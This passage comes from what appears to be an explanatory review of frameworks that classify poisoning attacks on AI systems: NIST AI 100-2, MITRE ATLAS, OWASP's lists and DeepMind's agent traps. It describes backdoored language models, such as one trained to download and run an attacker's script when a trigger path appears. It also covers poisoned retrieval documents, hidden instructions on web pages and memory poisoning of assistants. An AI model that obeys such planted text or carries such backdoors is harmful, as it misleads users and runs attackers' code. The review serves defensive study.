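An operator could also use the logs to detect an attack before anyone complains. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for a document that keeps appearing in unrelated users' sessions. This would catch a page written to match all kinds of questions, but the competitor's page appears only when people ask about a Marlow travel kettle, as an honest page would. The page's age and source are more useful. An operator could flag any claim about product safety that rests on a single website created in the past few months. Some of those websites would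 be genuine, so somebody would have to check them. Zhang and colleagues report no measured results for their retrieval checks or their checks on ratings.

The paper also leaves out attacks on training data, where records are harder to use because a model doesn't log which documents shaped an answer. A developer can still keep the date and address of every page it collects, along with a list of the models trained on each collection. If the recall story turns up in a model's answers with search switched off, the developer can look for it in the collected text, see when it first appeared and identify other models trained on the same pages. This would show which models to test next, though it wouldn't prove that those pages caused the answer.

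## Taxonomies that classify attacks by their properties

Some taxonomies sort whole attacks by their properties, such as what the attacker can alter and how much of the system's behaviour they want to change, rather than dividing an attack into steps as kill chains do. Researchers published the main ones between 2006 and 2025, and each new one covered attacks or systems that the previous one had not.

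### Three axes for filters

The learning systems that worried security researchers in 2006 were mostly filters that sort email or network traffic into harmless and hostile. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes attacks on such systems along three axes.

The influence property divides attacks into causative and exploratory ones. A causative attack alters the filter's training data to change what it learns, while an exploratory attack probes the trained filter or causes it to make mistakes without changing its training.

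An attack's specificity ranges from targeted, where the attacker cares about one message or a small group of messages, to indiscriminate, where the attacker accepts any mistake of the kind they want.

The security violation is a loss of integrity if a filter lets hostile material through as harmless. It is a loss of availability if the filter makes so many mistakes that people can't use it, for example because it blocks their ordinary mail.

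These axes give eight combinations. All data poisoning is causative, so it covers four of them. The dashes mark the other four, which are exploratory.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Somebody submits variants of one ransomware family until VirusTotal misclassifies that family | A competitor sends spam worded like Marlow's newsletter, so that a filter learns to block the newsletter |
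| Causative, indiscriminate | Spammers report spam as "not spam" so that Gmail lets more of it through | An attacker fills spam with everyday words, so that a filter learns to block honest mail |
| Exploratory, targeted | – | – |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | – | – |

The newsletter example is invented. Vassilev and colleagues report that in 2008 Nelson and other researchers designed an attack like the one with everyday words. Their spam contained long runs of words from legitimate emails, and a filter trained on it blocked more legitimate messages.

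Barreno and colleagues extended the scheme in *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010), describing attacks as games between attacker and defender and applying the axes to a working spam filter. Huang, Joseph and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of violation in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011). Poisoning can also violate privacy, as in the 2024 experiment where a trigger made language models repeat confidential instructions.

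The axes describe the attacker's access and aim separately. The spammers who target Gmail and the competitor who wants to block Marlow's newsletter both corrupt what a filter learns. But an operator would notice the spammers' attack when more spam reached inboxes, and would notice the competitor's attack only when someone realized a newsletter hadn't arrived.

The grid fits modern systems less well because it assumes a filter that can make only two kinds of mistake. A chatbot that reports a false kettle recall has neither let a hostile message through nor blocked a legitimate one. Backdoors are also hard to classify, because the attacker alters the training data and then relies on a trigger in a later input, so the attack falls in both halves of the influence axis. Researchers demonstrated the first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets, only in 2017.

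### How the victim trains

*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a 2023 journal article by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, surveys more than 100 papers on poisoning and covers only the causative half of the grid. It divides poisoning into indiscriminate attacks (which make the model worse in general), targeted attacks and backdoors.

They cross these kinds with three ways the victim might get a model: training it from scratch, fine-tuning a model somebody else has trained, or paying an outside party to train it.

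| | Trains from scratch | Fine-tunes an existing model | Pays someone else to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | Corrupted tokens throughout the pre-training text | Wrong labels throughout a small fine-tuning set | A contractor returns a model that performs badly |
| Targeted | 1,000 altered images in LAION-400M that get one picture misclassified | Poison Frogs, in which altered dogs get one fish misclassified | A contractor trains the model to misread one picture |
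| Backdoor | 250 documents that link a trigger to gibberish | Fine-tuning examples that make Llama obey harmful requests after a trigger | A cloud service changes the model's structure so that it responds to a trigger |

What an attacker can do depends on how the victim trains the model. If the victim trains from scratch on public data, the attacker may control only a few examples. If the victim fine-tunes a public model, the attacker can download the same model and test poisoned examples on it beforehand. The attack in Poison Frogs, for example, requires knowing how the network represents an image. The attacker can get this from the public network if the victim retrains only the last part of it, because the representation stays the same.

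An outside trainer has far more power than an attacker who can only poison the data, because the trainer can also alter the training program. Checking the dataset for poison would not protect the customer, who would have to inspect the finished model or choose a trainer they trust.

### NIST's two trees

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST AI 100-2 E2025, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. It covers poisoning as well as other attacks. Vassilev and colleagues say that the 2023 survey inspired their classes of poisoning, and Alina Oprea helped write both works.

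Vassilev and colleagues first classify attacks by the type of system attacked, and draw a separate tree for each type. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to something, as a spam filter does, and generative AI produces content. In each tree, every attacker objective is a circle surrounded by a ring of capabilities, and lines lead from the capabilities to the attacks they make possible.

A reader classifies an attack first by its objective and then by what the attacker controls. For predictive AI, an attacker who wants to violate integrity and controls some training data can carry out targeted poisoning. An attacker who also controls the finished model's inputs can use a backdoor.

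The predictive tree lists six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, the test data, the model, or its source code; the ability to query the model; and "label limit". The last is really a restriction, since the attacker can't choose the labels on the poisoned examples. It leads to clean-label attacks.

The generative tree has only four attacker capabilities: control of the training data, control of the model, access to queries, and "resource control", which means the ability to change documents or web pages that the model reads after deployment. Resource control has no counterpart in the predictive tree, and it lets Marlow's competitor reach a search assistant.

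The attacker's knowledge has no ring of its own because the same class of attack can require different amounts of it. An attacker can degrade a classifier he knows nothing about by adding wrongly labelled training examples, though he may need a lot of them. An attacker who knows the model and its training data can calculate which examples would do the most damage. One with partial knowledge can make the calculation on a substitute model and hope that the same examples work on the real one.

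### Poisoning classes and their defences

The chapter on predictive AI divides poisoning into four classes. The first three match those of the 2023 survey, under slightly different names, and the fourth covers attacks that change the model directly.

| Class | NIST codes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | NISTAML.013, or .012 for the clean-label version | A 2006 attack fed false patterns to a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms |
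| Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 | Altered training images get one chosen picture misclassified |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023, or .021 for the clean-label version | A face recognition system misidentifies anyone who wears a certain pair of sunglasses |
| Model poisoning | NISTAML.011 for availability, .026 for integrity | Devices that train a shared model send it harmful updates |

The classes help defenders because they require different checks. Availability poisoning usually shows up in ordinary accuracy tests. A developer can also test each training example separately and reject any that lowers the model's accuracy. This filtering does little against targeted poisoning, which may leave overall accuracy unchanged.

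Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. They cite a proof that no defence can fully succeed against a related attack, which targets a whole subgroup, such as all records that share certain features. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the model, reduces the risk but may make the model less accurate.

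A defender can try to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger by searching for a small change to the input that reliably makes the model give one particular answer. This works best when the trigger is a fixed mark in a fixed place, but attackers have since used triggers that move around, spread over the whole image or change with the input. Without some assumption about the attack, it is also theoretically impossible to distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

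Most research on model poisoning concerns federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending updates to a server. The server can leave out updates that look suspicious, but attackers can design theirs to look normal. Backdoors planted this way mostly fade if the attackers' devices stop taking part.

### Where NIST files poisoned documents and ratings

The index sorts attacks on generative AI by objective, but the chapter on them groups them by the attacker's route. Its main sections cover supply-chain attacks, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. This makes attacks on retrieved content and feedback hard to find.

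Vassilev and colleagues begin the supply-chain section with AI developers' dependence on outsiders for data, trained models and plugins. They put both data poisoning and model poisoning of generative systems in this section. They cover poisoned human feedback in part of one sentence under data poisoning, where they say that attacks can reach reinforcement learning from human feedback and cite the experiment by Rando and Tramèr. In that sentence they mention the large number of people who contribute such data, but not users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

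The document covers attacks by users on a system that keeps learning in its chapter on predictive AI rather than the one on generative AI. The chapter's section on real-world poisoning includes the cases of Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal, although Tay was a chatbot.

The section on indirect prompt injection divides attacks by their effect:

- In an availability attack, hidden text might order the model to carry out a long task before it answers, or tell it that it may not search the web.
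- In an integrity attack, the text might make it give a false summary or leave out a source.
- In a privacy attack, it might make an email assistant forward messages to the attacker.

A third party carries out these attacks, and the user is often the victim.

NIST calls retrieval poisoning "knowledge-base poisoning" and lists it as one of five techniques for integrity attacks under indirect prompt injection. The main example, PoisonedRAG, is an odd fit because the texts in its main attack contain false statements but no instructions. It can be included because the glossary defines indirect prompt injection by the attacker's access, as prompt injection carried out by controlling a resource. Under that definition, a web page that falsely reports a kettle recall and one that orders the assistant to ignore Marlow can be in the same class.

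The index codes show the same gaps. The first two digits after the point give the branch, with 01 for availability, 02 for integrity, 03 for privacy, 04 for misuse and 05 for supply chain. A third digit identifies the attack. For example, NISTAML.024 is targeted poisoning in the integrity branch.

| Attack | Where the text discusses it | Closest code |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pre-training data | Supply chain, data poisoning | NISTAML.013, data poisoning |
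| A poisoned model on a public hub | Supply chain, model poisoning | NISTAML.051, supply-chain model poisoning |
| Poisoned human feedback | Supply chain, data poisoning | None of its own; .013 |
| Hidden instructions in a web page | Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection |
| Knowledge-base poisoning | Indirect prompt injection, integrity attacks | None of its own; .015, or .027 for its effect |

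An attack keeps the same code when it appears in more than one branch, so the digits can be misleading. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015, where 01 stands for availability, even when it falsifies an answer or leaks data. Data poisoning has the same problem because its code, NISTAML.013, appears in the text only beside the section on degrading predictive models. A reader who uses the code to look up the poisoning of a language model finds a discussion of spam filters and worm signatures.

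Unlike the other four branches, the supply-chain branch describes how the attacker gets in. The misuse branch looks incomplete because it lists only prompt injection, even though the supply-chain section describes a backdoor, planted through poisoned feedback, that switches off a model's restrictions.

These gaps matter more if people use the codes as a standard. In a presentation, Vassilev said the index allows precise references to attacks and could help companies build products that check compliance. A product that relied on the codes could record that a supplier had tested for NISTAML.015, but not whether the supplier had tested for false documents or only for hidden instructions.

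### What changed between editions

Vassilev and colleagues released the first draft of their taxonomy in March 2023. The final version came out in January 2024, although its report number includes 2023, and the next edition followed in March 2025.

The January 2024 edition called the fourth objective for generative AI "abuse". Vassilev and colleagues defined this as repurposing a system for the attacker's own ends, which could describe almost any attack. Their examples included fraud, malware and getting Microsoft's Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. But they also listed spreading disinformation through a chatbot as an integrity violation, so the false kettle recall would have fitted either heading.

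The 2025 edition replaced abuse with "misuse enablement", which covers only attempts to get around restrictions a system's owner has placed on it. Attacks that make a chatbot give false answers now count as integrity violations. The earlier edition defined an integrity violation as a predictive model giving incorrect outputs. The new definition also requires the outputs to serve the attacker's objective, so it no longer covers accidental errors.

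Other changes bring the generative chapter closer to how people use these systems. The new edition adds knowledge-base poisoning, poisoned feedback and a section on agents. It drops a section on model files that run hidden code when opened. Such files are dangerous, but the flaw is in ordinary software and doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Control of the model also replaces source-code control in the list of capabilities for generative AI.

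NIST expected the index, which is also new, to make communication between practitioners more consistent. It omits some codes that appear in the text, including one for hidden instructions that slow a system down by giving it a long task. Since June 2025, the web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on page x, where the index begins.

NIST (2025) planned to update the taxonomy every year, but the report's page lists no later edition. NIST uploaded a corrected PDF in April 2025 with changes to the authors' affiliations and the descriptions of figures.

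### A closer description of language-model poisoning

NIST's classes of poisoning come mainly from research on classifiers, where an attack changes one label to another. A poisoned language model might instead insult someone, favour a political party or write insecure code. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) argue that terms borrowed from image classification don't describe attacks on language models well. They searched for published attacks on the training of language models, selected 65 papers and recorded 34 traits of each.

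The threat model built from these traits has two parts: specifications, which describe what the attacker does, and metrics, which measure how well the attack works. The scheme covers only attacks on training, including fine-tuning, so it excludes retrieval poisoning.

The first of four specifications is the poison set, which is the data the attacker chooses to poison. The trigger function is the change the attacker makes to each input, which they can combine with a change to the answer the model learns to give. The poison behaviour is what the attacker wants the finished model to do. Deployment covers whether the attacker supplies poisoned data or a poisoned model, and whether anyone has to insert a trigger later.

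Each of the first three can be concrete, referring to particular words, or "meta", referring to a meaning, style or other property that many texts could share.

| Specification | Concrete example | Meta example |
|---|---|---|
| Poison set | Every request that contains the word "Marlow" | Every request about product safety |
| Trigger | The letters "cf" at the end of a sentence | A sentence rewritten in biblical style |
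| Poison behaviour | The answer contains one particular word | The answer contains an insult of any kind |

A defender can find the trigger "cf" with a text search, but can't find biblical style that way because no single string appears in every sentence written in it. Even the order of clauses can serve as a meta-trigger. An attacker could change "The kettle boils quickly when it is full" to "When it is full, the kettle boils quickly" without making a reviewer suspicious.

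Almost all the attacks in the review insert or replace text. Fendley and colleagues think researchers should also study deletion, in which an attacker removes words or whole examples. Deletion would be hard to spot by inspecting the data, because everything left would be genuine.

The deployment specification includes an "identity trigger", which leaves the input unchanged. The shopping assistant that favours the competitor's kettle whenever a question mentions limescale has this kind of trigger, because customers type the word themselves.

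### Measuring an attack

Fendley and colleagues use six metrics: attack success rate, clean performance, efficiency, persistence, clean label and stealthiness. They count seven when they treat the stealthiness of the data and of the model separately. The formula for the success rate is an average over poisoned test cases:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(M_p) = \frac{1}{|T_p|} \sum_{(x,y) \in T_p} F\big(y, M_p(x)\big)$$

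$M_p$ is the poisoned model, and $T_p$ is the set of test cases after the attacker has applied the trigger. Each case has an input $x$ and a reference answer $y$, and $|T_p|$ is the number of cases. $F$ scores the model's answer from 0 (failure) to 1 (success).

The attacker decides what counts as success by choosing $F$. For a classifier, $F$ can be 1 if the model gives the wrong label. For generated text, it might be a judge's rating. Suppose a judge scores 50 answers to questions about limescale. Thirty answers recommend only the competitor's kettle and score 1, ten rank it first among several and score 0.5, and the other ten score 0. The success rate is (30 + 5)/50, or 70%. It would be 60% if the judge accepted only complete successes, and 80% if partial successes counted in full.

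Clean performance is a similar average over the test cases without poison, $T_c$:

$$\mathrm{CPM} = \frac{1}{|T_c|} \sum_{(x,y) \in T_c} \mathrm{CPF}\big(M_p(x), y\big)$$

CPM stands for clean performance metric. CPF, the clean performance function, scores one ordinary answer, for example by whether it is correct. The result is hard to interpret without an unpoisoned model's score on the same cases. An assistant that answers 80% of questions correctly might be undamaged, or its accuracy might have dropped from 90%.

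Persistence is the attack's success rate after a later step such as further fine-tuning or an attempt to remove the backdoor. Efficiency compares the attack's results with the poison rate.

Measuring poison as a share of the training data can mislead when an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples. By poison rate, Souly and colleagues' 250 gibberish documents look about 22 times as efficient in the largest model as in the smallest, although the attacker wrote the same number for both. Reporting both the number and the share would avoid this problem.

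The clean-label metric is less ready for use. Researchers normally classify an attack as either clean-label or not, but Fendley and colleagues propose a numerical score called human label disagreement. However, their formula adds one whenever a person would give an example the same label as the attacker, so it measures agreement. It is also expensive, because people have to label the poisoned examples.

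### What researchers mean by stealthy

In the papers compared, researchers used "stealthiness" in incompatible ways. Some meant that a poisoned example was hard to detect, while others meant that the attacker had poisoned only a small share of the data. Still others called an attack stealthy because the poisoned examples' labels looked correct or because the model performed normally on clean inputs.

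An attack can be stealthy in one of these senses and conspicuous in another. The 250 gibberish documents are a tiny share of the training data but easy to recognise. The answers in *Phantom Transfer* look harmless, but they usually made up the entire fine-tuning set. A developer who asked for protection against "stealthy" poisoning could get a tool that catches only one of these attacks.

Fendley and colleagues give most of these meanings separate metrics, which they call efficiency, clean label and clean performance. They use "stealthiness" only for avoiding detection, by people or by software. Input stealthiness is how well the poisoned data avoids detection, and could be measured by scoring how natural each text reads. Model stealthiness is how well the trained model avoids detection, and could be measured by checking whether its internal activations show a statistical pattern typical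 of backdoors. An attack can have high input stealthiness but low model stealthiness.

### One attack in full

The file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pre-training shows how the threat model works in practice.

| Part of the threat model | The file-path backdoor |
|---|---|
| Poison set | New documents added to the pre-training text |
| Trigger function | Concrete: a file path that contains an AI company's name |
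| Poison behaviour | Concrete: download and run a script from the attacker's server |
| Deployment | Data poisoning; an identity trigger if a user at the company types the path |
| Success rate | 92.7% of test prompts, with up to 32 attempts at each |
| Clean performance | 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model |
| Efficiency | That success rate at a poison rate of 0.1%, or about 100 million of 100 billion tokens |
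| Persistence | 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning, 92.7% after reinforcement learning |
| Clean label | Not applicable |
| Stealthiness | Ordinary prose in many styles, which leaves few duplicates for a filter to find |

Laying out the attack this way helps show what the headline success rate of 92.7% depends on. The formula for the success rate scores one answer per prompt, not the best of 32. If all prompts were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, a chance of about 8% per attempt would be enough for at least one of 32 attempts to succeed on 92.7% of prompts.

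The definitions also fit this attack poorly. Fendley and colleagues describe the poison set as a part of the original clean data that the attacker modifies, but Hu and colleagues wrote new documents. The clean-label metric doesn't apply, because pre-training text has no labels for a person to check. Both ideas come from classifiers, where every training example already has a label.

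## Catalogues for defenders and policymakers

Fendley and colleagues designed their threat model for researchers who compare experiments. A security team that finds a strange note in an assistant's memory needs a name for the attack, a list of similar cases and advice on what to do. An official who decides how a ministry may use AI needs a simpler overview. Several organisations publish catalogues for these readers.

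### Technique numbers in MITRE ATLAS

Each entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes a technique an attacker can use to achieve a tactic, such as persistence. The entry gives the technique's number, a short definition, its tactic and a maturity rating, and lists any sub-techniques and known mitigations. insidejob's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, a copy of one entry, shows the rating "demonstrated", meaning the technique has worked in research or under controlled conditions.

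Eight techniques are closely related to poisoned data, retrieved content and agents. The examples are invented.

| Number | Technique | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0020 | Poison Training Data | Alters or adds data that a developer will use for training | Forum posts about the false Marlow recall |
| AML.T0019 | Publish Poisoned Datasets | Releases a poisoned dataset for others to use | A set of kettle reviews on a public hub, with Marlow's ratings lowered |
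| AML.T0066 | Retrieval Content Crafting | Writes text that will match users' questions | A page headed "Are Marlow kettles safe?" |
| AML.T0070 | RAG Poisoning | Gets text into the collection that a RAG system searches | An employee adds the recall to the company wiki |
| AML.T0071 | False RAG Entry Injection | Hides a fake document inside a real one, so that the model reads it as a separate search result | A forum post that contains an imitation of a regulator's notice |
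| AML.T0080 | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Changes the agent's memory (sub-technique .000) or the current conversation (.001) | A saved note to avoid Marlow kettles |
| AML.T0099 | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Puts content where an agent's tool will fetch it | A false recall notice in a shared folder |
| AML.T0110 | AI Agent Tool Poisoning | Alters the tool itself | A price-comparison tool that leaves out Marlow |

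One attack can involve several of these numbered techniques, so counting the techniques in its incident reports doesn't tell a team how many attacks there were. Marlow's competitor uses Retrieval Content Crafting when he writes his page and RAG Poisoning when he gets it into the assistant's collection.

A single MITRE or NIST code can also cover attacks that need different defences. In MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099), the planted content may be false information or a prompt injection. A product that removes hidden instructions could be marketed as addressing AML.T0099 and still let the recall story through.

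The last two techniques in the table have similar names but affect different things. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers changes to a tool's description, its settings or the results it returns. Defenders would have to compare the tool with a trusted copy to find such changes, because checking the documents in a shared folder wouldn't reveal them.

MITRE's *Memory* says an assistant's memory is easy to corrupt because users tell the assistant in ordinary conversation what to remember, and an attacker who gets a prompt into the conversation can do the same. PromptRiskDB, another site that copies ATLAS entries, lists only one mitigation for this sub-technique. MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defences that links attacks to countermeasures through the digital objects they involve, such as files. The D3FEND pages for MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, the memory sub-technique and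 the two tool techniques list no such objects yet and carry a request for contributions.

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS, based on Zenity's own list of attacks on agents. These include context poisoning and its memory variant. Such contributions help ATLAS keep up with new products, but the catalogue may grow fastest where companies have something to sell. None of the eight techniques in the table deals specifically with false ratings. ATLAS classifies the Tay case, for example, as poisoned training data.

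### How Microsoft coded a real case

An analyst codes a case by breaking it into steps and giving each step a technique number. Microsoft coded the "Summarize with AI" buttons this way, using one technique from ATT&CK and two from ATLAS.

| Step | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor clicks the button, which opens an assistant | T1204.001, User Execution: Malicious Link (ATT&CK) | Execution |
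| The prompt in the link gives the assistant an instruction | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | Execution |
| The assistant saves the company as a trusted source | AML.T0080.000, AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | Persistence |

A security team can use the coding to work out where to look for evidence. The first step leaves a record of a click, the second leaves a prompt in a web address, and the third leaves a note in the assistant's memory. Microsoft also published searches that find links to AI assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". These searches would miss a link that made the same request in other words, and could flag a harmless prompt that a colleague had shared.

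The prompt injection step falls between two ATLAS categories: direct injection, where the attacker enters the prompt, and indirect injection. A company writes the prompt behind the button, but the prompt reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it. Microsoft used the general number, AML.T0051, so it didn't have to choose between the two.

Microsoft's report also uses two names for AML.T0080. The main text calls it "Memory Poisoning", while the table of techniques uses MITRE's name, which includes the word "context". Searching by number is therefore a more reliable way to find related cases than searching by name.

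The codes don't record who carried out the attack or whether it worked. They would be the same if a government had planted the notes. Microsoft gave no code for the final effect, a biased recommendation. The "demonstrated" rating doesn't show how often a technique succeeds in practice.

### OWASP's list and its changing numbers

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks for people who build products on language models. Respan (2026), which sells security testing for agents, dates the current edition to 3 August 2026 and says that auditors and corporate buyers treat the list as a baseline, though it has no legal force. Hundreds of experts contributed to this edition, according to OWASP (2026), and security companies sponsor the project behind it.

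Most risks have changed position since the first edition, and their numbers have changed with them.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| Data and model poisoning | LLM03, as training data poisoning | LLM04 | LLM05 |
| Misinformation | LLM09, as overreliance | LLM09 | LLM07 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | LLM08 | LLM09 |

A number without a year can therefore mislead. If a supplier promised last year to test for LLM04, that meant data poisoning, but under the 2026 list the same promise would cover supply-chain risks.

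OWASP's entry *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* has a description, five examples of the risk, ten ways to reduce it, five attack scenarios and a reading list. Much of its advice is sensible, such as recording where data came from, checking suppliers and keeping old versions of a dataset so that changes show up.

Other parts of the 2025 entry are less reliable. It states that split-view poisoning and frontrunning exploit "model training dynamics", but Carlini and colleagues' attacks exploited lapsed domains and the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots. It suggests federated learning for testing or improving robustness, although this kind of shared training lets attackers send harmful updates. It also recommends RAG to reduce hallucinations, without mentioning that RAG gives outsiders another place to plant text.

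OWASP has broadened its entry on poisoning. According to Respan, the 2026 version covers any point where a system takes in, transforms, retrieves or reuses data. It also covers fine-tuning used to remove a model's safety training. OWASP preferred to add new attacks to existing entries because many narrow categories would have fragmented the list.

This breadth makes the entries overlap. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers systems that find documents by comparing vectors. Some of its risks don't involve planted text, such as recovering private text from its vector or showing one customer's documents to another. But its example of data poisoning is a job applicant who hides an instruction in white text on a white CV, which is indirect prompt injection. Respan described a clearer boundary in 2026, saying that vector weaknesses exploit how the system searches, so they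 can cause harm even when the retrieved text contains no instructions.

Even with that boundary, the competitor's false recall page fits several entries. It is poisoned data that the system retrieves (LLM05), its wording exploits the search (LLM09), and the assistant's false answer is misinformation (LLM07). If the competitor adds a hidden instruction, the page is also a prompt injection (LLM01). Two companies could report the same attack under different entries, which would make incident counts less reliable.

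### Ranking by votes and by incidents

Practitioners' votes alone decided the earlier rankings. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by Invicti, another security company.

Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. That is possible, but the count would also be low if the attacks rarely succeeded or if the databases missed them. As with the OpenClaw advisories, a chatbot's reliance on a planted web page may not count as a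 product flaw.

Misinformation had the opposite result. It ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in incidents, and rose from ninth to seventh. The entry includes ordinary model mistakes, so the incidents don't show how often somebody planted the false information.

The published weights don't fully explain the order. Suppose OWASP had averaged the two ranks, where a lower score is better. Prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best on incidents, would score at least

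$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5$$

A risk ranked second on both measures would score 2 and finish ahead of prompt injection. Sensitive information disclosure may have ranked second on both, since it finished second overall and Invicti reports that votes and incidents fully agreed on it. Prompt injection still came first, so OWASP probably combined something other than ranks, such as each risk's share of the votes.

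Poisoning and vector weaknesses each fell one place, but this doesn't mean either became less common. A risk can fall in the ranking because another rises, as excessive agency did from sixth place to third. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. Limiting these is also a defence against a poisoned agent.

A general ranking may also suit a particular organisation badly. *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) lists fifty attacks and scores them for schools and universities on damage, reproducibility, ease of attack, number of people affected and ease of discovery. The attacks it rates critical are token smuggling, adversarial prompts, direct injection and multi-step jailbreaks, all of which an attacker carries out through the model's input. That makes sense for a school whose students can type into the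 system but can't edit its training data. A company that fine-tunes its own model on customers' conversations would have more reason to worry about poisoning.

The 2026 edition has an appendix that links each risk to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, and names the version of each. This makes it easier to translate a finding from one catalogue to another. The nine include two NIST documents, which cover risk management and generative AI, but not NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2. A team that uses AI 100-2 codes therefore has to make its own translation.

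### Memory and the agentic list

OWASP has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. The LLM list covers models as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that act, with tools and memory that lasts between sessions. Attacks on a system's memory fall mainly under the agentic list's ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning.

*ASI06*, an unofficial guide to that entry, explains the division by saying that the LLM list treats each request as a fresh conversation. This is no longer quite right, since Respan reports that the list's 2026 entry on prompt injection includes instructions that survive in memory. The "Summarize with AI" buttons therefore fit both lists, and OWASP recommends reading the two together.

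The separate entry is still useful because stopping prompt injection and cleaning up a memory are different tasks. Schneider's *Memory poisoning in AI agents* recommends recording where each memory came from, giving more weight to trusted memories during retrieval, and watching for changes in the agent's behaviour. With a record of sources, the operator could find and delete every note that came from a particular website, whereas a filter on incoming content can't remove notes that are already stored.

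### Official guidance on securing data

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. It divides the risks into three areas: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift.

The supply-chain part covers data from other organisations and the web, and lists split-view poisoning and frontrunning as attacks. The part on modified data covers deliberate poisoning. It also covers false information, misleading descriptions of a dataset, statistical bias and duplicate records, some of which can occur by accident.

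Data drift happens without an attacker, when the data a system receives in use gradually becomes different from its training data, for instance because shoppers start asking about a new type of kettle. Including drift makes the guidance less tidy as a taxonomy of attacks but more useful to an operator, who may notice only that the system is getting worse and has to find out why.

The agencies recommend tracking the origin of data, checking cryptographic hashes and using digital signatures to confirm who approved each change. A buyer can require these measures in a contract and check whether the supplier follows them. But Marlow's competitor could sign his own false page, and the signature would be valid. The guidance is also less useful for live web searches and user ratings, where nobody approves a fixed dataset in advance.

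### Traps for agents

*AI Agent Traps* (2026), by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, covers web content designed to mislead or exploit AI agents. It sorts this content into six classes by the part of the system it affects.

| Class | What it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | The agent's perception | Text that the agent reads but that people can't see on the page |
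| Semantic manipulation | Its reasoning | An article that makes Marlow kettles seem dangerous through one-sided wording |
| Cognitive state | Its memory, stored knowledge and learning | A false recall notice in a collection that the agent searches |
| Behavioural control | Its actions | A page that makes a shopping agent order the competitor's kettle |
| Systemic | Many agents together | A false report of a shortage that sends thousands of shopping agents to the same shop |
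| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising the agent | A page that leads the agent to write a reassuring summary, so that the shopper approves the order |

These classes help a developer decide which part of an agent to protect. Removing invisible text helps against the first example but not the second, where all the text is visible. A search for false statements can also miss attacks in the second class, because each sentence may be true.

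The last two classes cover harm beyond a single agent. A shopping agent that reacts to a report of a shortage may be acting reasonably, and the damage occurs only because thousands of other agents do the same. In the final example, requiring human approval doesn't protect the shopper, because the attacker has influenced what the shopper reads before approving.

The classes overlap when one page has several effects. For example, a hidden instruction to save a false note involves both the agent's perception and its memory. The scheme also focuses on what agents encounter while they work, so it barely covers how an attacker gets poisoned documents into pre-training data.

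### A building with three floors

Hershkovitz wrote for national security officials and engineers, who he thinks often misunderstand each other when discussing AI. His shared framework for them is a building with three floors. The ground floor holds the data that a system learns from or retrieves. The middle floor holds the algorithms that determine how a model absorbs and reproduces this information. The top floor holds the applications, where the model's output influences people's decisions. He based the framework partly on the military's tactical, operational and strategic levels of war, and partly on the layers that engineers use to describe software.

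His main claim is that manipulation at one level can spread to the levels above or below it. The file-path backdoor is good experimental evidence that it can spread upwards, from poisoned documents to a finished agent's actions. It could plausibly spread downwards too, because users' ratings of an application can become training data. This happened with GPT-4o, though no attacker was involved.

The building analogy is useful for explaining to an official why a fault in a briefing tool may have started in a dataset that the ministry never saw. Hershkovitz also warns that analysts and AI systems both rely on sources such as Wikipedia, so an analyst who checks the tool's answer there may find the same false edit that misled the model, which would not be independent confirmation.

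The layered model is too coarse for deciding what to repair. It puts training text and retrieved documents in the same bottom layer, although a bad document is much easier to remove from a search index than from what an AI system has learned. The layered model also doesn't show how likely an attack is to spread from one layer to the next.

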